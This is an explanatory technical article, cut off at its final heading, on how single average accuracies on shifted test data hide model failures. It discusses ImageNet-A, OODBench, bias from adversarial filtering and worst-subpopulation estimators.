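# Selecting subsets of out-of-distribution test sets to expose hidden failures

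## What an average on shifted test data shows and hides

Developers train a machine-learning classifier on labelled examples, then test it on examples it has not seen. Test data is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or shifted, if it comes from a different source, such as another hospital or camera location. Researchers usually summarize an OOD test with one average accuracy per model. That average can look good even when a model fails on a large part of the data, so some researchers search OOD test sets for the examples on which models fail together, disagree, or reverse their ranking.

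Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras at fixed sites and want a classifier to name the animal in each picture, including pictures from sites that supplied no training data. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much worse a classifier does at new sites, using 57,868 photographs from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained on ten of the sites, then tested on photographs taken there on other days and on photographs from nine new sites. Leaving out empty frames, the classifier got 19% of the photographs wrong at familiar sites and 41% at new ones. The mix of species was similar, so unfamiliar animals probably do not account for the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than twice as high.

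One possible cause is the background. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that helps on ID data and misleads on some OOD data. If most of the bobcats in the training photographs walked past one particular rock, a classifier can score well by recognising the rock, but it will mislabel a coyote beside a similar rock. Beery and colleagues showed that a commercial image tagger recognised cows in Alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled them on beaches. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that used chest tubes as a cue. Doctors insert these tubes after diagnosis, so the cue is absent in patients whose collapsed lung has not yet been noticed.

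The word "some" in the definition matters because the shortcut still works at a new site where the rock again appears with bobcats. It causes errors only on photographs where that association doesn't hold, and one OOD test set can easily contain both kinds of photograph.

To see which examples are which, researchers need a correctness matrix: a table with one row per model and one column per test example, holding 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, write Z_ij for the entry of model i on example j. The model's OOD accuracy is the mean of its row. Selecting a subset amounts to selecting columns. Let s_j be 1 for an example that stays and 0 for one that goes; then the accuracy of model i on the selected subset is

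(Σ_j Z_ij s_j) / (Σ_j s_j).

The models and their answers stay fixed, and only the choice of columns varies.

Most publications leave the matrix out. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023) cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. In its example of what the missing detail can contain, a system that classified faces as male or female was right 90% of the time but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

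### DomainBed and WILDS

Much of the data for the later cases comes from two benchmark collections. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced one of them, DomainBed, which contains seven image datasets, each split into "domains" that differ in source or style. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches; VLCS combines four older photograph collections; Terra Incognita uses sites from the camera data above. The experimenter hides one domain, trains on the rest, tests on the hidden one, and averages over the choices of hidden domain. Standard training, which minimises the error on all the training data pooled together, averaged 67.0% accuracy across the datasets, with individual datasets ranging from 41.2% to 98.0%. None of the eight specialised algorithms in the comparison improved on that average by more than about a percentage point.

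WILDS, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), has ten datasets whose shifts arise in real applications. Its iWildCam dataset covers 323 cameras and 182 animal species, with different cameras for training and testing. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, and CivilComments contains online comments, some of which mention one or more of eight demographic identities. WILDS sometimes scores a model on its worst group instead of its average. For the satellite images, the score is the accuracy in the worst region, so in one illustration a model with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa scores 32.8%. This exposes failures only on groups that were labeled in advance. It would miss a failure on bobcats beside a rock, because the dataset doesn't record whether a rock is present.

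### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how a model's accuracy on shifted data relates to its accuracy on ID data. For each pair of data sources, they trained many models on the first source, varying the architecture, training settings and amount of data. They tested every model on both sources and plotted each one as a dot, with ID accuracy on the x-axis and OOD accuracy on the y-axis. In total, they used more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations.

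The dots often lay close to a rising straight line, meaning that models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and tested on a newly collected imitation of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997, over 1,060 models). R² was 0.984 for the satellite images. The fit was looser on the wildlife photographs, with an R² of 0.881 for models first trained on the large ImageNet collection and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. Longer training or more training data mostly moved a model along the line rather than off it.

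In these plots, Miller and colleagues transform each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, and it stretches the scale without limit towards 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% is therefore a step of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for a rise from 50% to 55%. Raw accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies must stop or bend somewhere. Miller and colleagues also found that the lines fit much better after the transformation.

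A toy model of theirs suggests why. Take two classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), so the probit of its accuracy is just θ·μ / σ‖θ‖. Now shift the data: μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ becomes γσ. The probit of the new accuracy is

(α/γ) × (probit of the old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖).

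In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term shrinks like 1/√d and all the classifiers fall near one line of slope α/γ. This argument requires Δ to be independent of the models. Miller and colleagues point out that the relation can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. Anyone who selects test examples by looking at the models' answers is in much the same position. The models can therefore fall near a line on the full test set but not on a selected subset.

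Two correlation coefficients summarise such plots. Let x_i and y_i be the transformed ID and OOD accuracies of model i, with means x̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²).

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when all dots lie on a rising line and −1 when all lie on a falling one. A value near 0 means there is no linear trend. The Spearman correlation replaces each accuracy with its rank among the models and then applies the same formula. It measures only how well the two orderings agree, so a few models with extreme accuracies can distort it far less than they can distort the Pearson correlation. When both coefficients are clearly negative, models that do better on ID data tend to do worse on the OOD examples, which is the inverse line. Salaudeen and colleagues treat Pearson values between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak, though this cutoff is only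 a convention.

Neither coefficient measures how much accuracy models lose under a shift. Every model could lose 30 points and the correlation could still be 1. Both coefficients also depend on the model population, the set of trained models plotted. A population that ranges from very poor to very good models will tend to show a positive correlation on almost any reasonable test. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for this when comparing OOD test sets for language models by removing the part of each OOD score that ID performance predicts, then correlating the remainders.

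### From a rising line to a claim about spurious correlations

Many researchers also concluded from this pattern that harmful spurious correlations must be rare in practice. They reasoned that if models raised their ID accuracy by relying on features that mislead on shifted data, models with higher ID accuracy would have lower OOD accuracy. In study after study, this did not happen.

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, provided the broadest support. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine architectures and examined 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy. On others, models with nearly equal ID accuracy differed widely on OOD data, every model failed, or no trend was visible. OOD accuracy never showed a downward trend as ID accuracy rose. They concluded that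 maximising ID accuracy was still a good strategy, and that trade-offs between accuracy and robustness "may not be very common in non-adversarially chosen test sets". The DomainBed results were consistent with this, since several of the algorithms that failed to beat standard training were designed to ignore features that change between domains.

Miller and colleagues note that if the line holds for the shifts that matter, choosing the best model for shifted data reduces to choosing the best model on the ID test set. But they also report exceptions, including Camelyon17, where models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the unseen hospital, and they say researchers should not work only on ID accuracy.

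Researchers have since disputed the inference for different reasons. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. They argued that earlier studies missed this because they sampled too narrow a range of models. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argued that the problem is in the test data. Benchmarks on which the two accuracies rise together lack the shifts that would make spurious features harmful, so they can't be used to test whether a model is robust to those features. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the search method OODSelect, object to the averaging itself. Their objection applies even with ordinary models and existing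 data, and can be shown with simple arithmetic.

### Two models and 1,000 photographs

A test set might contain 1,000 photographs from a new camera site, 700 taken in daylight and 300 taken at night in infrared. Model A does well in daylight and badly at night, while model B performs more evenly across the two.

| | 700 daylight photographs | 300 night photographs | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% (630 right) | 40% (120 right) | 75% (750 right) |
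| Model B | 70% (490 right) | 60% (180 right) | 67% (670 right) |

A ranks first by eight points on average, although B is better by 20 points on the night photographs. A's 20-point lead in daylight adds 0.7 × 20 = 14 points to its overall lead, and B's lead at night subtracts 0.3 × 20 = 6. With these margins, B would rank first only if night photographs made up more than half of the test set. A team that wants to study nocturnal animals would choose the wrong model if it relied on the average.

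Suppose A also has the higher ID accuracy. If we plot each model's accuracy on the photographs against its ID accuracy, the line through the two points rises when we use all 1,000 photographs and falls when we use only the 300. Any two points lie on a line, so a real study needs many models for a correlation to be informative, but an average can hide a reversal in the same way with thousands of models. A rising line over the whole test set shows that models with higher ID accuracy gain more than they lose, but not how large the part of the test set is where they do worse.

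Anyone could have named the night photographs as a group beforehand, but a search through the correctness matrix can pick out any set of photographs. At night B is right on 180 photographs and A on 120, so B gets at least 60 right that A gets wrong. On a subset of 60 such photographs, B scores 100% and A scores 0%. Almost any two models would yield some subset like this, including two copies of one network trained from different random starting points. Burnell and colleagues warn that findings from small slices of data can be artifacts of the slicing. They recommend large and varied test sets, corrections for multiple comparisons and, where possible, naming the important features in advance. A subset found by search therefore needs a further test, for instance on models that were not used to select it.

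How much a selected subset can tell us depends first on the rule that picked it. The main cases use four:

- **Examples that reference models get wrong.** The benchmark's makers choose one or more models and keep the examples that those models fail on. ImageNet-A works this way for image classifiers, and *OODBench* (2026) applies a related idea to models that handle both images and text.
- **Groups with high error for one model.** The search stays within a single row of the correctness matrix and looks for many zeros among examples that have something in common, such as infrared lighting.
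- **Examples on which models disagree.** Two models give different answers, so at least one must be wrong if only one answer is correct. Finding these examples requires no labels, which makes it possible to search a very large unlabelled collection and pay people to label only the few that it turns up.
- **Examples that reverse the ranking of models.** Here the search needs many rows at once, together with each model's ID accuracy, and it favours examples that the weaker models tend to get right and the stronger ones wrong.

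## Keeping the images that reference models get wrong: ImageNet-A and OODBench

Keeping only the examples that a reference model gets wrong selects the columns of the correctness matrix where that model's row is 0. The reference model therefore scores zero on the subset, and only the other models' rows provide new information. If models that were not used in the selection also fail on these examples, the failures are not unique to the reference model.

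### ImageNet-A

ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and its test images tend to be clear close-ups. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) suspected that classifiers use background cues to label many of these images correctly. They built a harder test set, ImageNet-A, by discarding images that a standard classifier labeled correctly.

ImageNet-A covers 200 of ImageNet's classes, chosen so that confusing two of them would be a glaring mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a subtle one, such as taking one breed of terrier for another. The candidate images for each class came from iNaturalist, a site where people post and label wildlife photographs, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test set was too small because the first filter would have left some classes with no images.

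The reference models were two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers. They classified ten crops of every photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded a photograph if the networks got any crop right, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Some mix-ups, such as those between Persian cat and lynx, dominated the remaining photographs, so a second filter kept at most 15 examples of each mix-up. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then spent several months choosing clear pictures that showed only one class.

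The dragonfly class started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80 of those. The finished set has 7,500 images across 200 classes. The first step removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, so the networks could classify most of the downloaded photographs correctly, at least when they had ten crops to try. A low score on ImageNet-A therefore reflects performance on the difficult photographs in the pool and does not estimate a model's accuracy on newly downloaded ones.

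Standard classifiers were right about 90% of the time or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A, and Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A itself at about 90%. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121 scored 2.16% and the much older AlexNet 1.77%, though neither had been used in the filtering. Errors do not always carry over between models in this way. In one earlier dataset of filtered text questions, the errors of the language model BERT had not carried over reliably to the weaker GPT-1.

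Altering the training images, such as by pasting parts of one picture into another, raised ResNet-50's score to 7.3% at best, and pretraining on about ten times as many images raised it to 11.4%. Changing the architecture helped more. The highest score in the paper's 2021 revision was 28.2%, for DeiT-base, which uses a transformer instead of ResNet's convolutions. All these scores are at least five years old and come from outdated models, so they do not show how hard ImageNet-A is for current ones.

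Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and noticed that classifiers repeatedly associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and feeders with hummingbirds. These are plausible spurious correlations, but they gave no count of how many of the 7,500 images involve one. They also trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it still scored below 2% on the rest. That suggests the images do not share one simple trait that a model could learn to correct for, although 30 training images per class is not many.

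*Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) applied a similar rule to object detection, where a model must locate objects as well as name them, and used human annotators to check the labels.

### How OODBench picks its questions

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. Developers train such models on enormous and often undisclosed collections, so an outsider can seldom be sure that a test image comes from a source not used in training. *OODBench*, released in February 2026, therefore uses its own definition of "OOD", which covers any object in a picture that is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form, like a skateboard made of cake. Because the benchmark's ID data come from the same image collections as its OOD data, "unflagged" and "flagged" are safer names for the two groups.

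OODBench takes its images from four existing datasets that already list the objects in each picture. COCO has everyday photographs with 80 object categories, and LVIS has natural scenes with much finer categories. Cityscapes and nuScenes contain street scenes filmed from cars, including 6,019 frames from the nuScenes front camera. OODBench's makers turned labels such as "human.pedestrian.adult" into plain English and dropped vague ones such as "debris". They then selected pairs, each consisting of one image and one category of object in it.

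Two reference models then score every pair. Both, CLIP and BLIP-2, learned to match images with captions. In the version of this training that the paper analyses, the model sees an image x with one true caption and several random ones, and learns a score f(x, c) that makes the true caption c the most probable choice. If the training succeeded perfectly, the score would be

f(x, c) = τ · log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ] + b(x),

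where τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often the image and the caption go together than they would by chance. A low score thus means a weak tie between the picture and the word.

Write S(x, c) for the score that a real model gives. The model flags a pair if either of two conditions holds:

- S(x, c) is below a threshold T, which the makers set at 0.05.
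- Some other category scores higher for the same image, so that S(x, c) minus the highest score among the other categories is negative.

As written, the second condition flags every object in a picture except the one with the top score. A cup on a table can qualify just because "person" fits the photograph better. The term b(x) cancels when categories are compared within a single image, but not when scores from different images are compared with the same threshold, unless the scores are normalised first. The derivation therefore supports the ranking condition better than the threshold.

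Pairs that both CLIP and BLIP-2 flag form the hard set, and pairs that only one of them flags form the simple set. The comparison data are drawn at random from pairs that neither model flagged. People then inspected samples of the flagged pairs to see whether they fitted the definition, but the paper does not say how many pairs they checked or rejected.

Each pair yields two questions, one asking whether the image contains the object and one asking whether it does not, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. The first version had about 77,000 questions, 51,000 simple and 26,000 hard. To save testing time, the makers kept at most 6,000 randomly drawn questions per dataset at each level of difficulty. That left about 40,000 questions, 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard. The cap also reduced nuScenes' share of the simple questions from half to little more than a quarter.

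### Results for ten vision-language models

The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unflagged pairs | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9 | 69.6 | 59.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
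| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |

Every model scored between 22 and 33 points lower on the hard set than on the unflagged pairs. All ten except Qwen2.5-VL did worst on the hard set, although the text of *OODBench* describes a steady decline for all. Many of the errors were failures to recognise objects that were present. LLaVA-NeXT recognised 84% of the objects in unflagged pairs and 41% of those in the hard set, and GPT-4o went from 96% to 71%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures, too, don't show how current models perform.

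These averages combine four datasets with very different results. On Cityscapes, Gemini fell from 96.9% on unflagged pairs to 86.8% on hard ones. On LVIS, it fell from 87.7% to 35.2%. All ten models scored below 50% on the hard LVIS questions, where random guessing would give about 50%, so their answers must contradict the labels systematically. A weakness shared by all ten models would produce this pattern, and so would wrong labels.

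Larger models did not always do better. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL beat the 7-billion-parameter version on the hard questions from COCO (80.6% against 77.7%), nuScenes and Cityscapes, but lost to it on LVIS. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the hard set by about nine or ten points for Gemini and the two InternVL models, but it cut GPT-4o's accuracy on unflagged pairs from 92% to 78%.

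### Is the hard set merely difficult?

Any large test set contains blurred, tiny or half-hidden objects. If the flagged pairs were simply more of these, their ordinary difficulty could explain the results without a distribution shift. OODBench tries to rule this out by building a second set from COCO that is difficult in this ordinary sense and comparing which models performed poorly on each.

They built this second set with YOLOv8, an object detector. For each object it proposed, they took the probability p that it gave to its own favourite category and computed a difficulty score,

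(1 − p)² · (−log p).

The selection score measures YOLOv8's uncertainty about an object without using the true label. An object classified with 90% confidence scores about 0.001, and one classified with 30% confidence scores about 0.59. The selected subset contains the highest-scoring objects in each category, 2,641 in all.

Nine of the ten models then answered questions about both sets. The makers recorded how many points each model lost on each set relative to the unflagged COCO pairs. Gemini lost 6 points on the detector's set and 25 on the flagged pairs, while LLaVA-NeXT lost 33 and 15. Across the nine models, the Pearson correlation between losses on the two sets was −0.65.

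The makers used the detector's rule to draw 1,000 more subsets of 500 difficult objects each, to find out how low a correlation could fall by chance. The failure pattern on every subset correlated above 0.9 with the pattern on the original difficult set. The two kinds of selection also rarely picked the same pairs. Only 206 of the 5,079 hard COCO pairs (about 4%, which the paper misprints as 0.04%) were in the detector's set.

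This is good evidence that CLIP and BLIP-2 flag something other than what makes YOLOv8 uncertain, but much weaker evidence that the flagged pairs are not just difficult. The 1,000 subsets were all made by applying one recipe to one collection with one detector, so they were bound to resemble each other. A set chosen for small objects, or with a different kind of detector, might also have correlated poorly with YOLOv8's choices without involving any shift, and there is no such set for comparison. Nine models is also a small sample, especially since two are from the InternVL family and two from the Qwen family. On its own, the correlation of −0.65 has a p-value of 0.059, so it is not significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level. It is safe to conclude that the patterns differ, but uncertain whether they are truly opposed.

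### Bias against the reference model

A filter that removes everything the reference model gets right may unfairly disadvantage that model in later comparisons, along with related models, which tend to make the same mistakes. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect for text in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the reference model on four test sets, which covered logical relations between sentences or everyday common sense.

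Phang and colleagues filtered the examples with AFLite, which uses the reference model to turn each example into a list of numbers. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, removes the test examples that a large enough share of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. Phang and colleagues then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples, using copies they had trained separately from the ones in the filter.

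Filtering with stronger reference models left harder tests. On MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest reference model. To check for bias, Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version filtered by its own base model. No model rose, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. Even without these cases, the ranking depended on the choice of reference model. This is probably partly noise, since on MNLI and a similar test the strongest filters left all the scores between 35% and 45%, close enough for a few answers to reorder the models.

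The problem also appears when people write new examples to fool a model. In the later rounds of one such dataset, ANLI, most models scored at chance, and RoBERTa-large, which the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below chance.

ImageNet-A shows slight signs of the same bias. VGG-16, an older network that does worse than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, scored 2.63% to ResNet-50's 2.17%. That gap is about 35 images, and with every score so close to zero, it is hard to tell a penalty from noise. Comparisons with larger gaps are more reliable. DeiT-base scored 28%, and having a different design from ResNet-50, the reference model, does not explain that score, because DenseNet-121 also has a different design and gained nothing from it.

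Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models together, or weighting examples by how many reference models select them. They warn that this would require more resources, and that the filter would still tend to pick examples that human annotators disagree on. They also advise against using the reference model to measure a test's difficulty.

*OODBench* follows some of this advice by using two reference models and testing others. It also repeated the selection of COCO pairs with two other image–text models, GroupViT and LiT, in place of CLIP and BLIP-2. The accuracy of the four retested vision-language models changed by at most 2.2 points, though Gemini and InternVL2, which had been less than a point apart, swapped ranks. This shows that the average difficulty does not depend on CLIP or BLIP-2 in particular. However, all four reference models match images with text, so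 they may share weaknesses.

The paper lists a CLIP network as the image-processing part of two of the ten tested models, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL. A strong bias against relatives of CLIP should have hurt these two most, but they had the smallest and third-smallest losses. Two models are too few to settle the matter, but their results show no sign of the penalty that Phang and colleagues found.

### The circularity objection

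If a benchmark defines OOD data as the data that models get wrong, then models do badly on OOD data by definition. Some research on detecting failures uses this definition, counting misclassified examples as OOD and correctly classified ones as ID. Every ordinary test set on which a model makes mistakes then contains OOD data, and distribution shift can no longer explain the model's errors, because those errors are used to define the shift.

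Both benchmarks are only partly circular. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, but this doesn't guarantee that DenseNet will get them wrong too. Similarly, OODBench selects images using low scores from CLIP and BLIP-2, which don't guarantee that GPT-4o will miss an object. The failures do carry over, which shows that the models share weaknesses but doesn't establish the cause.

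Showing that a shift causes the errors requires evidence other than the errors themselves. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues report a Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a neural network's representations of two image collections. The distance was about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's test set, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. The images do differ from ImageNet's, but they came from other websites, so some of the distance may have been there before any filtering.

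*OODBench* looks for such evidence in training data. It applies its flagging rule to COCO's training images, which many open models have learned from. For 50 such models with published lists of training data, it checks how often the text attached to an image names the flagged object. For 49 of the 50, the text named the object in at most 5% of the flagged pairs, with 95% confidence. A statistical comparison then found that the flagged pairs from the training images were equivalent, within a set tolerance, to those from the benchmark's validation images.

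This gives the definition some independent meaning, because it shows that captions and other training texts seldom mention the flagged objects. The figure would be more informative if compared with the rate for unflagged pairs. It also comes from images that the models had trained on, so the flagged objects are ones that training neglected rather than data from a new source. Many of the 50 models are closely related and have overlapping training data, so they provide fewer than 50 independent pieces of evidence.

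The training data of GPT-4o and Gemini are secret, so OODBench argues from their performance instead. Both models do significantly worse on the flagged pairs, by about as much as two open models do, and the paper concludes that the pairs are OOD for GPT-4o and Gemini too. The objection applies in full here, because the paper uses the drop in accuracy as evidence of a shift and also treats it as the shift's supposed effect.

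The choice of two reference models has a similar weakness. The makers tried using one to four, and the tested models generally did worst on the data selected by two reference models. They took this as a sign that two came closest to selecting the data that are truly OOD for such models. Since low accuracy guided this choice, the size of the drops in the table partly reflects a preference for large drops.

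One way to reduce the circularity of selecting images by model errors is to measure difficulty without checking whether answers are right. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained several copies of a network on the small images of CIFAR-10 and averaged their predicted probabilities for each class. They scored each test image by how widely this average was spread over the classes, which requires no labels. Most of the accuracy loss on three shifted versions of CIFAR-10 came from images with a wide spread, which often lacked clear features of any class.

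The copies also made confident, unanimous errors. Some of the misclassified images had wrong labels. Others, including some in CIFAR-10's own test set, showed aeroplanes over the sea, which the networks classified as ships. A rule that keeps every image several models get wrong would select both kinds as OOD.

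## Searching one model's errors: worst subpopulations and slice discovery

The circularity is complete when a search uses the errors of the model it is testing. If a classifier gets 20% of its test photographs wrong, those photographs form a subset with 100% error, but we learn nothing new from it. The search has to be limited to groups that someone could define without looking at the model's answers, such as photographs from one site or photographs taken at night. Methods that compare many models don't need to define groups this way.

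### The worst share of the data

Suppose a wildlife classifier mislabels 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% of the photographs from five camera sites, with equally many photographs from each site. Its average error is 20%. If a subset can contain any photographs, the worst fifth of the data has 100% error. If the subset has to be chosen by site, the worst fifth is the last site, with 60% error. The worst 40% is the last two sites, with 40% error, and the worst 60% is the last three, with 30%.

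Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, generalise this calculation. They choose a set of attributes Z, which might include region, year or a patient's age, and write μ(Z) for the model's average loss on examples with those attributes. The loss can be the error rate or another penalty for bad predictions. Their measure is the highest average loss over all subpopulations Q that make up at least a share α of the data and differ from the rest only in their mix of attributes:

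W_α = max over Q of E_Q[μ(Z)].

A subpopulation may include only some of the examples with a given attribute, but those examples must be chosen at random. In the five-site example, the worst 30% consists of all of the last site and a random half of the fourth, so its error is (20 × 60% + 10 × 20%) / 30 = 46.7%.

Unlike the worst-group scores in WILDS, W_α covers every sufficiently large group that the attributes can describe, including those defined by combinations. Combinations matter in a dataset that Li and colleagues use for predicting the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin, where the prediction error varies much more between groups defined by age and race together than between groups defined by either alone.

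The result depends heavily on the choice of Z. If Z contains only the region, the measure can find only regional failures. If it contains the whole input and the correct label, the search can again pick out individual errors, and the error rate of the worst fifth in the example returns to 100%.

A user who cannot settle on a share α can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which W_α stays within it. A smaller α means a more robust model. With a limit of 30% error, the smallest α for the five sites is 60%, so any group that makes up at least 60% of the data is within the limit, but some smaller groups exceed it.

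### Computing and estimating the worst case

Infinitely many subpopulations qualify, but an equivalent formula, called the dual, replaces the search over them with a search for one number η:

W_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] }.

This is because a subpopulation with a share of at least α can give no example more than 1/α times its weight in the full data. So for any η, the subpopulation's average loss is at most η plus 1/α times the average excess over η in the full data. The bound is tightest when η is the cut-off between the worst share α and the rest, and the worst share's average loss then equals the bound. For the five sites with α = 40%, η can be set to 20%. Only the last site exceeds this, by 40 points on a fifth of the data, so the formula gives 20 + (1/0.4) × 0.2 × 40 = 40%. In finance, the average loss over the worst share is called conditional value-at-risk.

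The formula requires μ(Z), which nobody observes directly. A tester sees the loss on each single example, not the average loss on all possible examples with the same attributes. Li and colleagues therefore work in two stages:

1. They divide the test data into several parts, set one part aside, and train a second model on the others to predict the first model's loss from Z.
2. On the part they set aside, they apply the dual formula to the predicted losses. They then add a correction for the gap between actual and predicted loss among the examples that the second model places in the worst share.

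They repeat this for each part and average the results.

With the correction, the estimate is close to the tested model's average actual loss on the fresh examples that the second model predicts will be worst. Overfitting in the second model cannot by itself make a group look bad, because the loss is measured on data that model was not fitted to. The greater danger is that the second model predicts poorly and picks a group that is not the worst one, which makes the estimate too low and the tested model look safer than it is.

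Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimation error shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of test examples, even if the second model improves more slowly. This result gives confidence intervals. Their bounds for finite test sets are proportional to 1/α, so halving the share α doubles the bound.

The guarantee applies to new data in which the mix of attributes changes but the average loss at each value of Z stays the same. A change in something Z leaves out can break this condition. For example, if Z records only region and year, and a new camera makes every picture blurrier, the loss can exceed the estimate for any α.

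### Comparing the worst case with new data

Li and colleagues tested whether the measure could be used to choose among four models for the WILDS satellite images. They computed it on 11,483 images from 2013 or earlier, then checked the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. All four had about 60% accuracy on the older images. A DenseNet trained to rely on features that work in every domain had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP had the lowest worst-case loss, and its lead grew as α became smaller.

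On the newer images, the CLIP-based model was the most accurate, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, where every model did worst, it scored 38% and the others 31% to 33%. The worst-case measure had identified the best model without any shifted data, while the average loss had not. But this is only one choice among four models, and CLIP was pretrained on about 400 times as many images as the others, so many practitioners would have chosen it anyway.

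On data from 4,788 warfarin patients, a simple linear model did as well by this measure as three other models, including more complex ones, even for the worst 5% of patients. All four did badly on that 5%, with losses up to six times the average.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a related method that can hold the distribution of some variables fixed. An unrestricted search for the patients on whom a diagnostic model performs worst may return mostly older patients. A reviewer who wants to know how the model performs when doctors order tests differently needs the age distribution to stay the same. The method therefore looks for the worst subpopulation in which the fixed variables have the same distribution as in the full data.

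They applied it to a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let lab test orders vary. The first hospital ordered tests for 11% of patients and a second hospital for 23%. Among the worst 39% of patients at the first hospital, the testing rate was also 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on them roughly matched its real accuracy at the second hospital. In theory, the estimate is only a lower limit on accuracy at such a hospital, so it may not match as closely elsewhere.

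The link between having a test ordered and having sepsis weakened as the worst-case group got smaller. The model apparently used a doctor's decision to order a test as a sign of disease, much as the lung model used chest tubes. That cue becomes less useful in a hospital that tests widely. Here the search led to a plausible spurious correlation because the attributes it could vary were few and easy to interpret.

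Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator mishandles the cut-off η, and that the estimator lacks the claimed statistical properties. The practical difference is probably small, because the dual formula is flat at its minimum and a slightly wrong cut-off barely changes the result. A more basic limit of both methods is that they only reweight situations already in the test data. As Subbaswamy and colleagues point out, data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform on events that occur only in intensive care.

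A high worst-case loss does not always mean that a better model could lower it. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), which tested medical prediction models, notes that the best achievable score can differ between groups of patients. A group might also have a high loss because its labels are wrong, or by chance if it is small and the search considered many groups.

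### Domino: finding groups that nobody has recorded

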